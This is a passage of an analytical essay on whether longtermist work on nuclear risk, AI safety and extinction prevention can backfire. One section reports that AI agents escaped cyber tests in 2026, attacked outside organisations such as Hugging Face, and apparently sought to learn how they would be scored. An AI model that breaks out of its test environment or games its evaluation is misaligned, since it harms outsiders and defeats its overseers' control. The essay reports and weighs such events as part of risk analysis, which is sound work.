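Treaties no longer restrain this competition. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, and China was never a party to it. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Later in February, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Neither country would be inspected under that promise, and either could exceed the limits fairly quickly by loading more warheads onto missiles it already has.

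### Disarmament and the race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of nuclear deterrence, argued in 2009 that abolishing nuclear weapons might create a worse difficulty than these. Countries would still know how to make the weapons, and would keep plans to rebuild them in an emergency. In a serious crisis, each would fear that its rival had already started. The first to finish a few bombs could threaten the others or destroy their factories, so each would have a reason to rush and to attack early. A dispute that today's arsenals would keep under control might then set off a nuclear war.

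Jonathan Schell argued in the 1980s that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could keep the peace. An attacker would gain nothing by cheating, because it would know that its victim could make new weapons and retaliate within weeks. This requires the victim's factories to survive the attack, and Schelling feared they would not. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether countries could protect their factories and inspectors could detect rearmament early.

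Mueller argues in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons were not needed to keep the peace after 1945, because the memory of world war and the destruction expected from another were deterrent enough. If he is right, a disarmed world would have fewer of the crises that Schelling feared. We can't test this against history, because no two nuclear-armed rivals have ever disarmed. South Africa gave up its bombs, but it had no nuclear-armed enemy worried that it might rebuild them.

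Whether disarmament backfires depends on what it is supposed to prevent. Countries that disarmed and then raced to rearm might have a handful of bombs each, whereas the world now has about 12,000 warheads. Disarmament could therefore make a nuclear attack more likely but human extinction less likely.

### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers often make a system safer by adding a backup. If two devices each fail once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. But if a fire that disables both happens once in 10,000 times, a joint failure is about 100 times as likely. Adding a third device that the same fire would destroy hardly helps.

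The political scientist Scott Sagan found cases throughout the history of American nuclear weapons in which a safeguard created a new danger. In the 1960s the United States kept a bomber in the air near Thule, in Greenland, to watch over an early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could tell commanders whether the cause was an attack or a breakdown. In January 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base and set off a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber. That would have looked like a Soviet attack, so the flight could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent.

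Sagan later applied the argument to guards at nuclear sites. Adding guards may make each one less attentive, because each relies on the others. Every new guard is also another person who might help a thief, just as a larger biodefence programme employs more people who could carry out an attack. Managers who trust their safeguards may also take greater risks.

No nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, even at Thule, where the bombs' conventional explosives went off, and this gives some grounds for confidence. Sagan replies that several near misses ended well partly through luck. His argument is strongest against backups that share a weakness with the original system, and it often supports removing the hazard instead. After the Thule crash, the United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on such patrols, which ended the risk of another crash but also removed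 a check on false alarms.

### Effects beyond the war itself

Even if a measure were certain to make nuclear war less likely without causing more crises, a longtermist would still need to know how the great powers would respond. This question is separate from whether humanity's survival is good in the long run. Rivals who no longer feared each other's missiles might cooperate to control other dangerous technologies. They might also compete harder to develop those technologies, because a dispute over them would no longer seem likely to end in nuclear war.

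In the 1970s the Soviet Union signed its first agreements with the United States to limit nuclear arms, and it also greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme. Nobody has shown that the agreements caused the expansion, which might have happened sooner or on a larger scale without them. Rauchhaus and his critics counted disputes and wars between pairs of countries, year by year. Even if they agreed on the counts, nobody could infer from them how a more secure peace would change the weapons that countries develop next.

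## How movement building and AI safety work can increase the danger

People who say they fear AI have founded, funded and staffed the companies that lead its development. Critics conclude that the effort to make AI safe has brought dangerous AI closer. That effort includes technical research, policy work and movement building, which means spreading concern about the problem and recruiting people to work on it. Much of the money and many of the recruits have come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

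### Warnings that helped to start AI companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to warn that an AI system far more intelligent than humans might kill everyone, but he also helped start the industry he now wants to stop. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, he helped introduce the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first funder. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) adds that he inspired one of those founders and influenced Thiel's early investments in AI.

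DeepMind set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in his critical history *What just happened?* (2026) that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had already given talks about the risks of AGI. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, also feared that a race to build AGI could cause human extinction. Salon (2024) argues that his money helped start that race.

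OpenAI's founders also trace the company partly to concern about AI safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and was "critical in the decision to start openai" (Smoking Robot 2023). Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that he thought Google's co-founder Larry Page cared too little about safety, and that he wanted a nonprofit "counterpoint" to Google (Gold, Delouya and Maruf 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years (Legum 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, granted it $30 million in 2017.

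While at OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors, partly on the grounds that good safety research needed more capable models. In 2021, he and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Ngo argues that Amodei's work on GPT-3 helped create the race that Anthropic now cites as a reason for competing.

Some of this testimony is self-interested. Musk was suing OpenAI, whose lawyer said Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company and left when he could not control it. The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Altman was answering a critic and may have enjoyed giving him the credit. Musk's later admission is more persuasive because it does him little good. In July 2026, he said that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally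 sped up the race he had hoped to slow (The News International, 2026, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*). By then he had founded another competitor, xAI. The judge in his lawsuit had called that "ironic" given the dangers his lawyers described (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*).

### Would the race have come anyway?

Defenders reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway, probably with less care. In the discussion of an earlier post by Ngo, also called *What just happened?*, one commenter argues that it was easier to make AI systems more capable than to make them safe. On this view, telling people how important AGI is will always lead some of them to try to build it, so the safety movement may have had no better strategy. Another commenter thinks that Anthropic has done more work on alignment (making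 AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) than whichever company would have taken its place.

The number of close competitors gives this reply some support. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to Ngo, points out that in July 2024 a model from Meta was one point behind Anthropic's best on the research organisation Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. A year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to slow down, Meta, xAI and Chinese companies could soon have overtaken them.

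Meta is a better example than xAI, whose founder also traces his involvement in AI to concern about safety. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI laboratory, never accepted the warnings about AI's dangers, so they can hardly have motivated him. But Meta's position in 2024 doesn't show what it would have done on its own, because by then ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had shown technology companies that people would pay for a chatbot.

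Ngo also objects that the people at OpenAI who said someone else would build these systems were often thinking of DeepMind, where safety researchers were using the same argument. DeepMind had paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. It began a serious effort to build its own only after Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and told his new colleagues that they were falling behind. Irving had moved for reasons connected with safety, and he helped bring about the competition that each company expected.

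Whether the warnings backfired depends on how much earlier they make dangerous AI arrive and how much more careful they make its developers. Suppose that each extra year of preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that having worried people in charge cuts it by four. The warnings then did net harm only if they brought AGI forward by more than four years. Nobody has measured any of these figures. Despite his criticism, Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

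### Scandal and political backlash

A movement can also recruit someone who discredits it. Sam Bankman-Fried went into finance to give his earnings away, a career path that effective altruists had encouraged. By 2022 his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had made him one of the movement's largest donors, and FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic. The exchange collapsed that November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and he received a 25-year prison sentence.

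The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists in December 2022. About half said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations or its leaders, and over 30% had substantially lost trust in its public figures. Average satisfaction with the community fell slightly but remained positive. The survey probably understates the damage, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to answer it, and it could not count people who would otherwise have joined later. It also did not measure whether politicians and scientists became less willing to listen to warnings about AI, which may matter most to a longtermist.

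Advocates can cause a backlash without being dishonest. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that some of the loudest voices on AI risk sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures before they had the evidence. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and left the issue polarised. By 2025 and 2026, he writes, AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving many political decisions. Amodei runs a company that would lose a great deal from the most extreme of those measures. Governments also had other reasons to favour AI, including economic growth and competition with China. But if he is even partly right, early campaigners used up public attention that would have been more useful once the danger was closer.

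### People drawn away from better work

Everyone recruited into AI safety could have done something else. Anthropic now employs Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, and Joe Carlsmith, who led the Open Philanthropy team that examined the beliefs behind the organization's priorities. Whether such moves help depends on what they do at the company and what they would have done elsewhere.

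Karnofsky argues that AI safety work has become much more useful than it was a few years ago, when people who wanted to help could do little except theorise or try to persuade others. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he lists 39 projects he would like to see, many with clear goals.

A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* takes the opposite view, saying that a significant group of safety advocates now makes excuses for the AI companies, either because they profit from them or because they have shaped themselves into people a leading company would hire. By comparison, the commenter says, effective altruists worried about engineered viruses have not founded virology companies to do the dangerous experiments first and more responsibly.

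Ngo admits that he joined OpenAI in large part for money, prestige and closeness to power. Before joining, he had downvoted an online post that criticised the safety community's silence about AI companies, and he now thinks he did so because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI. A movement that sends its most knowledgeable members into the companies may gain influence there but lose some of the people best able to criticise them in public.

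Bad research can also waste good researchers' time. A grant to a promising but mistaken line of work may attract people who would otherwise have found a better one, and a confusing account of a good idea may put others off it. These harms are small compared with speeding up AI, but almost any grant can cause them, including grants to people who would never work for an AI company.

### Safety methods that improve products

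The longest-running dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped to develop. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. Researchers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The safety researchers saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work would be too complex for people to check unaided.

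RLHF also turned language models into products. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from a model with over 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). He says the larger model had learned only from examples of good answers. ChatGPT used RLHF and drew many billions of dollars into AI. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, said of his company's experience that you "needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

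Paul Christiano, one of the method's main developers, defends it in two ways. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He also argues that holding the method back would have created an overhang, a gap between what AI systems could do and what people had yet got them to do. Companies would have underestimated the technology for longer and then invested in a rush. For the same reason, he would prefer that the first truly transformative AI system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. A company that has been spending little can suddenly multiply its spending, which would leave safety researchers less time to respond.

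Ngo rejects both defences. The raters' preferences suggest that example conversations were a poor substitute, as does Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which by his account lacked RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". The overhang argument also requires something else to slow progress later, since otherwise the whole process just finishes sooner. Safety advocates have made similar arguments for speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, which leaves little except the supply of chips to slow progress. Chips are now attracting heavy investment as well.

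Ngo has the stronger argument about whether RLHF improved chatbots, but that doesn't settle how much RLHF sped up AI. A somewhat worse chatbot might still have started the investment boom, either at the same time or a year later. The experiments compare answers to questions, so they provide little evidence about how investors would have reacted.

The same difficulty applies to other research. Anthropic's first paper described training a general-purpose assistant, a forerunner of its Claude models, as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that the company had to create the assistant to have something to align. He expects that the current effort to automate alignment research will make AI systems better at all kinds of AI research, and so speed up progress much more than its supporters expect. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may be less dangerous, though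 some alignment researchers worry that it too could help developers build more capable systems. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* doubts that the safety movement made much difference to interpretability research, because companies had commercial reasons to do it anyway. If so, the movement deserves less credit or blame for the results.

A supporter of technical safety research can accept much of this history and still think the research worthwhile. It may lead developers to build a dangerous system some years sooner without making them more likely to build one eventually. If nobody worked on alignment, developers would probably still build such a system, and would have no idea how to control it. This is a strong reply to anyone who would stop all alignment research, but a weaker defence of a particular project, which might add little to safety while speeding up AI development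 a good deal.

### Reassurance

Safety work can also increase the danger by making people less afraid. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how progress with current models has made people less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought existing methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, now puts the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 5–8% even if alignment research makes no further progress, down from 40–50%.

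Both men may be right. People should worry less when the evidence improves, and a researcher who leaves a problem that others have nearly solved can do more good elsewhere. Transformer objects that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved, and that more will appear as AI systems improve. Methods that work on today's models might fail on systems capable of deceiving the people who test them. In that case, reduced concern would lead people to work less on the problem just as it became harder.

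Like managers at nuclear sites, AI developers who trust a new safeguard may take greater risks, for example by releasing a more powerful model sooner. If the safeguard halves the danger of each risk but developers take twice as many, the total danger stays the same. A safeguard might also prevent a small disaster that would have frightened governments into acting before a large one. Few people would refuse to prevent an accident for that reason, but someone who cares only about total long-run value has to take the lost warning into account.

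### Regulation and rivalry

Strict rules may protect the companies already in the lead, because large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests that small ones cannot. In 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture AI regulation for their own benefit. LeCun worked at the time for Meta, which gave its models away and had its own reasons to oppose strict rules. Defenders of strict rules answer that lawmakers can exempt small developers. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

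A rule light enough to avoid this problem may achieve little. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* criticizes SB 53 for only making a company such as xAI follow its own safety framework, however primitive. A weak law could reassure the public without making anyone much safer, while a strict one might leave a few companies in control of an extremely powerful technology. Critics of regulation fear this concentration of power, and longtermists have reason to fear it too if those companies could keep their control for centuries.

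Warning governments about AGI can also backfire. An official who learns that AGI may decide the balance of power may conclude that the country must build it first, rather than that it must slow down. Ngo considers the campaign to make the US government take AGI more seriously one of the safety movement's current mistakes. He also says that plans built around a race between the United States and China make racing seem normal and trust seem naive. He reports that some people concerned with AI safety have directly helped their own side by working to make US visas easier for AI researchers to obtain, and that others have considered starting a European AI project because they like European values.

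Ngo's critic defends approaching the government, arguing that voluntary promises failed to restrain xAI and that only a state can compel a company that refuses to cooperate. The critic also doubts that the United States and China could just trust each other, since the United States and the Soviet Union went through the Cuban missile crisis before they agreed to their first nuclear test ban in 1963. But this defense has to assume that an alarmed government will restrain its own companies as well as its rivals, and Ngo doesn't show that governments would have ignored AGI if safety advocates had kept quiet.

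### The cyber tests of 2026

Companies test whether their models can break into computer systems, partly to find out how dangerous the models are and what safeguards they need. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of such a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April.

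These tests harmed outsiders they were partly meant to protect. The companies then became more cautious. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September Amodei called on the industry to control the pace of progress and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

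People can reasonably disagree about whether the tests did more good than harm. Without them, the companies might have discovered the same behaviour only after selling the models to millions of customers, when an attack could have been much worse. But the pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk, on 3 September. The incidents also showed hostile governments and criminals what a large group of agents could do, an attention hazard of the kind that worries biologists. Halting tests has a downside too, because a company that stops measuring a danger may know less about the next model.

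These incidents did limited damage that was fairly easy to trace. Their effect on how carefully companies will build much more powerful systems is far larger and harder to trace, and it could be good or bad. If the new controls last, the tests may turn out to have been among the most useful safety work of the year. But if companies conclude that a brief pause is enough to contain such incidents, the tests may have made them less careful.

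### How practitioners judge their own chances

In an online discussion, one longtermist grantmaker doubted that any longtermist action could have more than about a 60% or 70% chance of being net positive for the long-term future. They warned readers not to rely on the exact figures, and explained that any particular project, such as a study of one flaw in one type of AI model, helps only if a long series of assumptions holds.

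Work with a 60% chance of doing good can also have negative expected value, if the harm in the other 40% of cases is large enough. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people who seem certain their work is good may only mean that it is good in expectation, and may accept that it could well turn out badly.

The grantmaker suggested treating a career as a series of slightly favourable bets. Suppose someone makes 100 grants, each with a 60% chance of adding one unit of value and a 40% chance of removing one. The expected total is 100 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 20 units. If the grants succeed or fail independently, the chance that the total is positive is about 97%, much higher than the 60% chance that any one grant does good.

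The same grantmaker gave reasons to distrust this result. One disastrous grant could do more harm than all the others do good, since a single loss of 30 units would wipe out the expected gain of 20. The grants also tend to rest on the same assumptions. If all 100 depend on the assumption that drawing talented people into AI safety does not speed up AI, they may all succeed or fail together. The chance that the total is positive then stays at 60%, no matter how many grants the person makes.

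## Whether preventing extinction is itself good

An intervention that reduces extinction risk exactly as planned still lacks outcome robustness if the future it makes possible is bad. Longtermists value survival mainly for the sake of those who would live later, so they have to consider what those lives would be like.

Suppose an intervention raises the probability that humanity survives by *p*. Let *S* be the expected value of a future with our descendants and *E* the expected value of a future without them. The intervention is then worth

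*p* × (*S* − *E*)

A successful intervention makes *p* positive, so the sign of its value depends on the difference in brackets. With *p* at 0.001, *S* at 100 and *E* at 0, the intervention is worth 0.1. If *S* is −50 instead, it is worth −0.05. But if *S* is −50 and *E* is −80, because something worse would take humanity's place, it is worth 0.03.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the most detailed defence of a positive sign in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They assume that what matters is the total welfare of all conscious beings, and that most of this welfare lies in futures where our descendants settle other planets, since those futures contain the most lives. Fanciullo explains in *Why prevent human extinction?* that some theorists think humanity's existence also has value of its own, which would raise *S*.

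The formula leaves out side effects. Preventing pandemics and nuclear wars also prevents smaller catastrophes, whose survivors might have worse values or develop AI recklessly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this benefit is about half as large as the benefit of avoiding extinction. Someone who expects space settlement to go badly may not see it as a benefit, since a catastrophe that prevented settlement might do some good.

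### How the future could be bad

It is unclear whether a future that simply extended today's world into space would be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most human lives are worth living and that most lives on factory farms are not. They are unsure about wild animals, but most small ones die young and painfully, and there may be 100 million or more insects and spiders for each human.

In one model, the expected value of settling space was positive when each being's welfare was weighted by its number of neurons, but negative when it was weighted by the square root of that number. If a human has a million times as many neurons as an insect, one human counts as much as a million insects under the first rule but only a thousand under the second, and no experiment could show which rule is right.

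Our descendants may also create conscious computer programs, as workers or in simulations, and these could greatly outnumber their makers. Evolution may have made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure, because one injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves those chances as much. Programmers could avoid that imbalance in the programs they create, but they could also treat the programs as factory farms treat animals, and might find it even harder to sympathise with programs than with animals.

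The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that survival need not lead to utopia, and that either humans or misaligned AI could spread suffering through space. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that such "s-risks" are about as severe and probable as extinction. Bad values could also become permanent through lock-in, an event after which some feature of civilisation lasts for a very long time. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that even an AI that faithfully followed today's values could lock in today's moral mistakes.

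How much these dangers lower *S* depends on whether happiness can make up for extreme suffering. If it can't, a future in which nearly everyone flourishes may still be worse than no future at all. People who think it can, and who simply add up welfare, must accept that a world of blissful people is worse than one with countless people in torment, provided the second also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

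### The case for optimism

Agents generally pursue what is good for them, and better technology lets them get more of it. Cooperation usually benefits everyone involved, and a civilisation able to settle space has probably learned to cooperate, or it would have destroyed itself first. So the people in charge will probably live well.

How well powerless beings live depends on what the powerful want for others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future agents might share the values we would hold after long reflection, or care about completely different things, but would very rarely want exactly what we would hate. Few people want suffering for its own sake. Societies have rules against hurting others but not against helping them. Factory farms exist because people want meat, not because they want animals to suffer, so even slight concern for animals might end them once cheap alternatives exist.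 Moral concern has also widened over the centuries, as the abolition of slavery shows.

Optimists can expect the future to be good overall even if they think most possible futures are bad. Suppose there is a 10% chance that benevolent agents create a future worth 100, a 1% chance that malicious ones create a future worth −100, and an 89% chance that indifferent ones create a future worth −5. The expected value is 10 − 1 − 4.45, or 4.55. The benevolent futures outweigh the others because only benevolent agents would devote vast resources to making lives go well.

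Competition might eliminate benevolent agents. Paul Christiano replies that competition would favour patience rather than selfishness, because altruists who care about the distant future have as much reason as anyone to survive and gather resources. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, doubts this because humane values have only mild control over the world today, and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

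The optimists make a good case that deliberate cruelty will be rare, but a weaker one that indifference will do little harm. If the indifferent futures in the example were worth −11 instead of −5, the total would be negative. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering that people cause would not have foreseen the growth of factory farming. Careless agents may also produce bad lives more easily than good ones, if a good life requires freedom, friendship, knowledge and pleasure together while agony alone is enough to make a life terrible.

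### Near misses in AI alignment

An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would have little use for people, happy or unhappy. An AI that has learned most human values but gets an important one wrong might keep vast numbers of people alive in terrible conditions. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls this a near miss and warns that it could cause astronomical amounts of suffering.

A small accident shows how this could happen. Researchers at OpenAI were using human ratings to train a version of GPT-2, an early language model, when a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to write the kind of text the raters had marked lowest. It could do so only because the researchers had taught it what people disliked.

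Alignment research could therefore make success more likely and still do harm. In the hypothetical example below, complete failure is worth −10, a near miss −1,000 and success 100.

| | Complete failure | Near miss | Success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the research | 50% | 2% | 48% | 23 |
| Research that adds one point to the risk of a near miss | 40% | 3% | 57% | 23 |
| Research that adds two points | 40% | 4% | 56% | 12 |

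There is no good evidence for any of these figures. Many errors, such as making an AI slightly too cautious, would be fairly harmless, and researchers can look specifically for the dangerous ones. Complete failure might also be much worse than −10, because an AI that did not care about welfare could create huge numbers of conscious programs as tools. The possibility of near misses is a good reason to guard against reversed or distorted goals, but it does not show that alignment research is harmful overall.

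### Who would replace humanity

If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might settle this part of the universe. Let *q* be the probability that someone else would use the resources our descendants would have used. Even a person who expects humanity's future to be bad should want to prevent extinction if the replacement's future would be more than 1/*q* times as bad. If *q* is 50%, the replacement's future has to be more than twice as bad.

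Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect our descendants to share more of our values than another species would. They conclude that pessimists about humanity should become considerably less opposed to preventing extinction, and that optimists should become somewhat less enthusiastic about it, since extinction would be less of a loss if a decent species replaced us.

This comparison rests on very little evidence, because we know of only one species that might settle space. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and some animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms. A replacement would probably arrive millions or even billions of years later and could by then reach less of the universe, so a cruel one could do less harm.

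Extinction caused by misaligned AI is different, because the AI would probably settle space itself, which makes *q* close to one. The question is then whether humans or the AI would do better. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly every moral view would favour humans, while DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can say. It is therefore consistent to support work against AI takeover and be unsure about work against pandemics.

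Our descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. A rough calculation by Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggests this could outweigh the suffering our descendants would cause. The calculation assumes they would spend 40 times as much on promoting what we would value as on opposing it. A critic who accepted every other step but lowered that ratio to 10 got the opposite answer.

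### Leaving the decision to later generations

Nick Bostrom and the philosopher William MacAskill have suggested that people need not judge now whether the future will be good. If humanity survives, later generations can study the question and, if the future looks bad, stop expanding or even let the species die out. Extinction permanently removes that choice. Survival therefore has option value, the benefit of deciding later with better information.

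The argument assumes that our successors will be wiser than we are, will want to do what is right, and will still be able to choose. They will probably know more, but it is much less certain that they will give up the wealth of other planets for moral reasons. They may also lose the ability to choose. DiGiovanni points out that settlers in distant star systems might be too far apart to coordinate, and people who had lost control to an AI would have no say.

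These assumptions are least likely to hold in the worst futures. Siebe Rozendal argues in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* that people wise, powerful and united enough to end a bad future would probably not have let it become bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up values for settling space. They suppose we are equally unsure whether reflection would lead us to prioritize preventing suffering and whether good or indifferent agents will be in charge.

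| What we would believe after reflection | Indifferent agents in charge | Good agents in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering has priority | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decide not to settle |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

The option to stop raises the average of the four outcomes from −3.75 to −1.25, but it doesn't change the outcome worth −100.

Some option value remains, since later generations might discover something that changes how we should think about suffering. Lukas Gloor, whom *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes at length, accepts this. But an option to stop can also do harm, because a small group could use it to end a flourishing civilisation. Jim Buhler, who writes about cluelessness, adds that the option value argument works only if survival would do more good in a good future than harm in a bad one, which is part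 of what the argument was meant to let us leave undecided.

None of this is a reason to cause extinction. If nobody can tell whether survival or extinction is better, nobody has grounds to prefer extinction. Trying to cause it would also betray everyone who wants humanity to continue, and a failed attempt might produce a disaster that left the survivors crueller. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives.

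### How sure anyone would have to be

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, examines how confident longtermists must be that the future is good. It argues that if we know nothing about its value, good and bad futures are equally likely and the expected value of the future is zero. Preventing extinction would then matter only because it saves people from dying in the catastrophe.

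The preprint applies this to a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion on health systems to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They counted 10^16 future years of life, and five of their six estimates of the cost per year saved were $50 or less. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, at 50 years each, leaves 4 × 10^11 years, which makes every estimate 25,000 times higher and the lowest about $3,000. The preprint's own figures are about 100 times lower than these, apparently because it left out the 1% risk reduction.

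The preprint also claims that a 50.1% chance of a good future would be enough to make four of the six figures competitive with the charities, which seems far too low. If the future is either good or equally bad, the two possibilities almost cancel at 50.1%, leaving 0.2% of the original benefit and making each year of life 500 times as expensive. For those four figures to be competitive, the chance of a good future would have to be about 66%.

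The required confidence in a good future falls as the future gets larger. The preprint calls the future astronomically valuable if its expected value is at least that of 10^14 good lives. If 10^18 people are still to be born, a 50.01% chance of a good future is enough, and with 10^24 people, 50.00000001% is enough. Longtermists therefore need only the slightest reason for optimism, but an equally slight reason for pessimism would make survival astronomically bad, and no evidence about the far future is precise enough to distinguish the two.

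Buhler argues that any verdict on whether human survival is good depends on judgement calls, meaning intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. He lists more than a dozen questions that anyone reaching a verdict has to answer, including which animals are conscious and how rival civilisations would treat each other. Two equally capable people with the same evidence could weigh the answers differently and reach opposite conclusions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call reducing extinction risk "robustly positive", but they mean that it looks good on many moral views, and they accept that it may look neutral on the most sceptical one.

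Buhler also thinks we have no reason to trust these intuitions, because evolution never favoured people who correctly judged what would improve the far future. A commenter objected that good judgement might have another source, or that a strong intuition might justify a belief by itself. Physicists have come to understand atoms, though evolution did not select our ancestors for that either. But physicists can correct their intuitions by experiment, and nobody alive today will find out whether humanity's survival made the universe better.

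## How far ahead the effects of an intervention can be predicted

An intervention that could help or harm in several ways might still be good in expectation if evidence showed that the benefits usually outweigh the harms. Researchers have tested how well people predict political and technological change, and people do better than sceptics sometimes claim. But nearly all of this research concerns an easier task than the one longtermists face.

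A government considering strict inspections to stop a neighbour from building nuclear weapons can ask how likely the neighbour is to have a bomb in 25 years, which means predicting a variable. To estimate how much the inspections would change that probability, it has to predict an effect. A longtermist also has to predict the effect on total value, which is whether that change would make the whole future better or worse.

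A forecaster who is good at predicting what will happen may still be bad at predicting the effects of an intervention. Suppose inspections are in place and a forecaster correctly gives a neighbouring country a 10% chance of getting a nuclear bomb. Without the inspections, the chance might have been 20%, or only 5% if the inspections provoke the country into starting a weapons programme. The forecaster would get the same score in both cases, because we only observe what happens with the inspections in place.

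### Forecasts of political events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known tests of political forecasting in the 1980s. He asked 284 experts for the probability of events one, three or five years ahead, inside and outside their own fields. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recall that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields or a simple rule that projected past rates of change forward. Accuracy also fell for more distant events. Tetlock once wrote that it had declined towards chance by five years, but the philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that it was still significantly above chance.

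Tetlock had also asked small groups in 1988 and 1997 about the next 25 years, and by 2022 he could score their answers. Forecasters in both years judged which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and those in 1997 also judged which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

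| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 13 in 1988, 34 in 1997 | 34 in 1997 |
| Questions for each period | 42 | 40 |
| Share that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average score over 5, 10 and 25 years | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Growth in error for each extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

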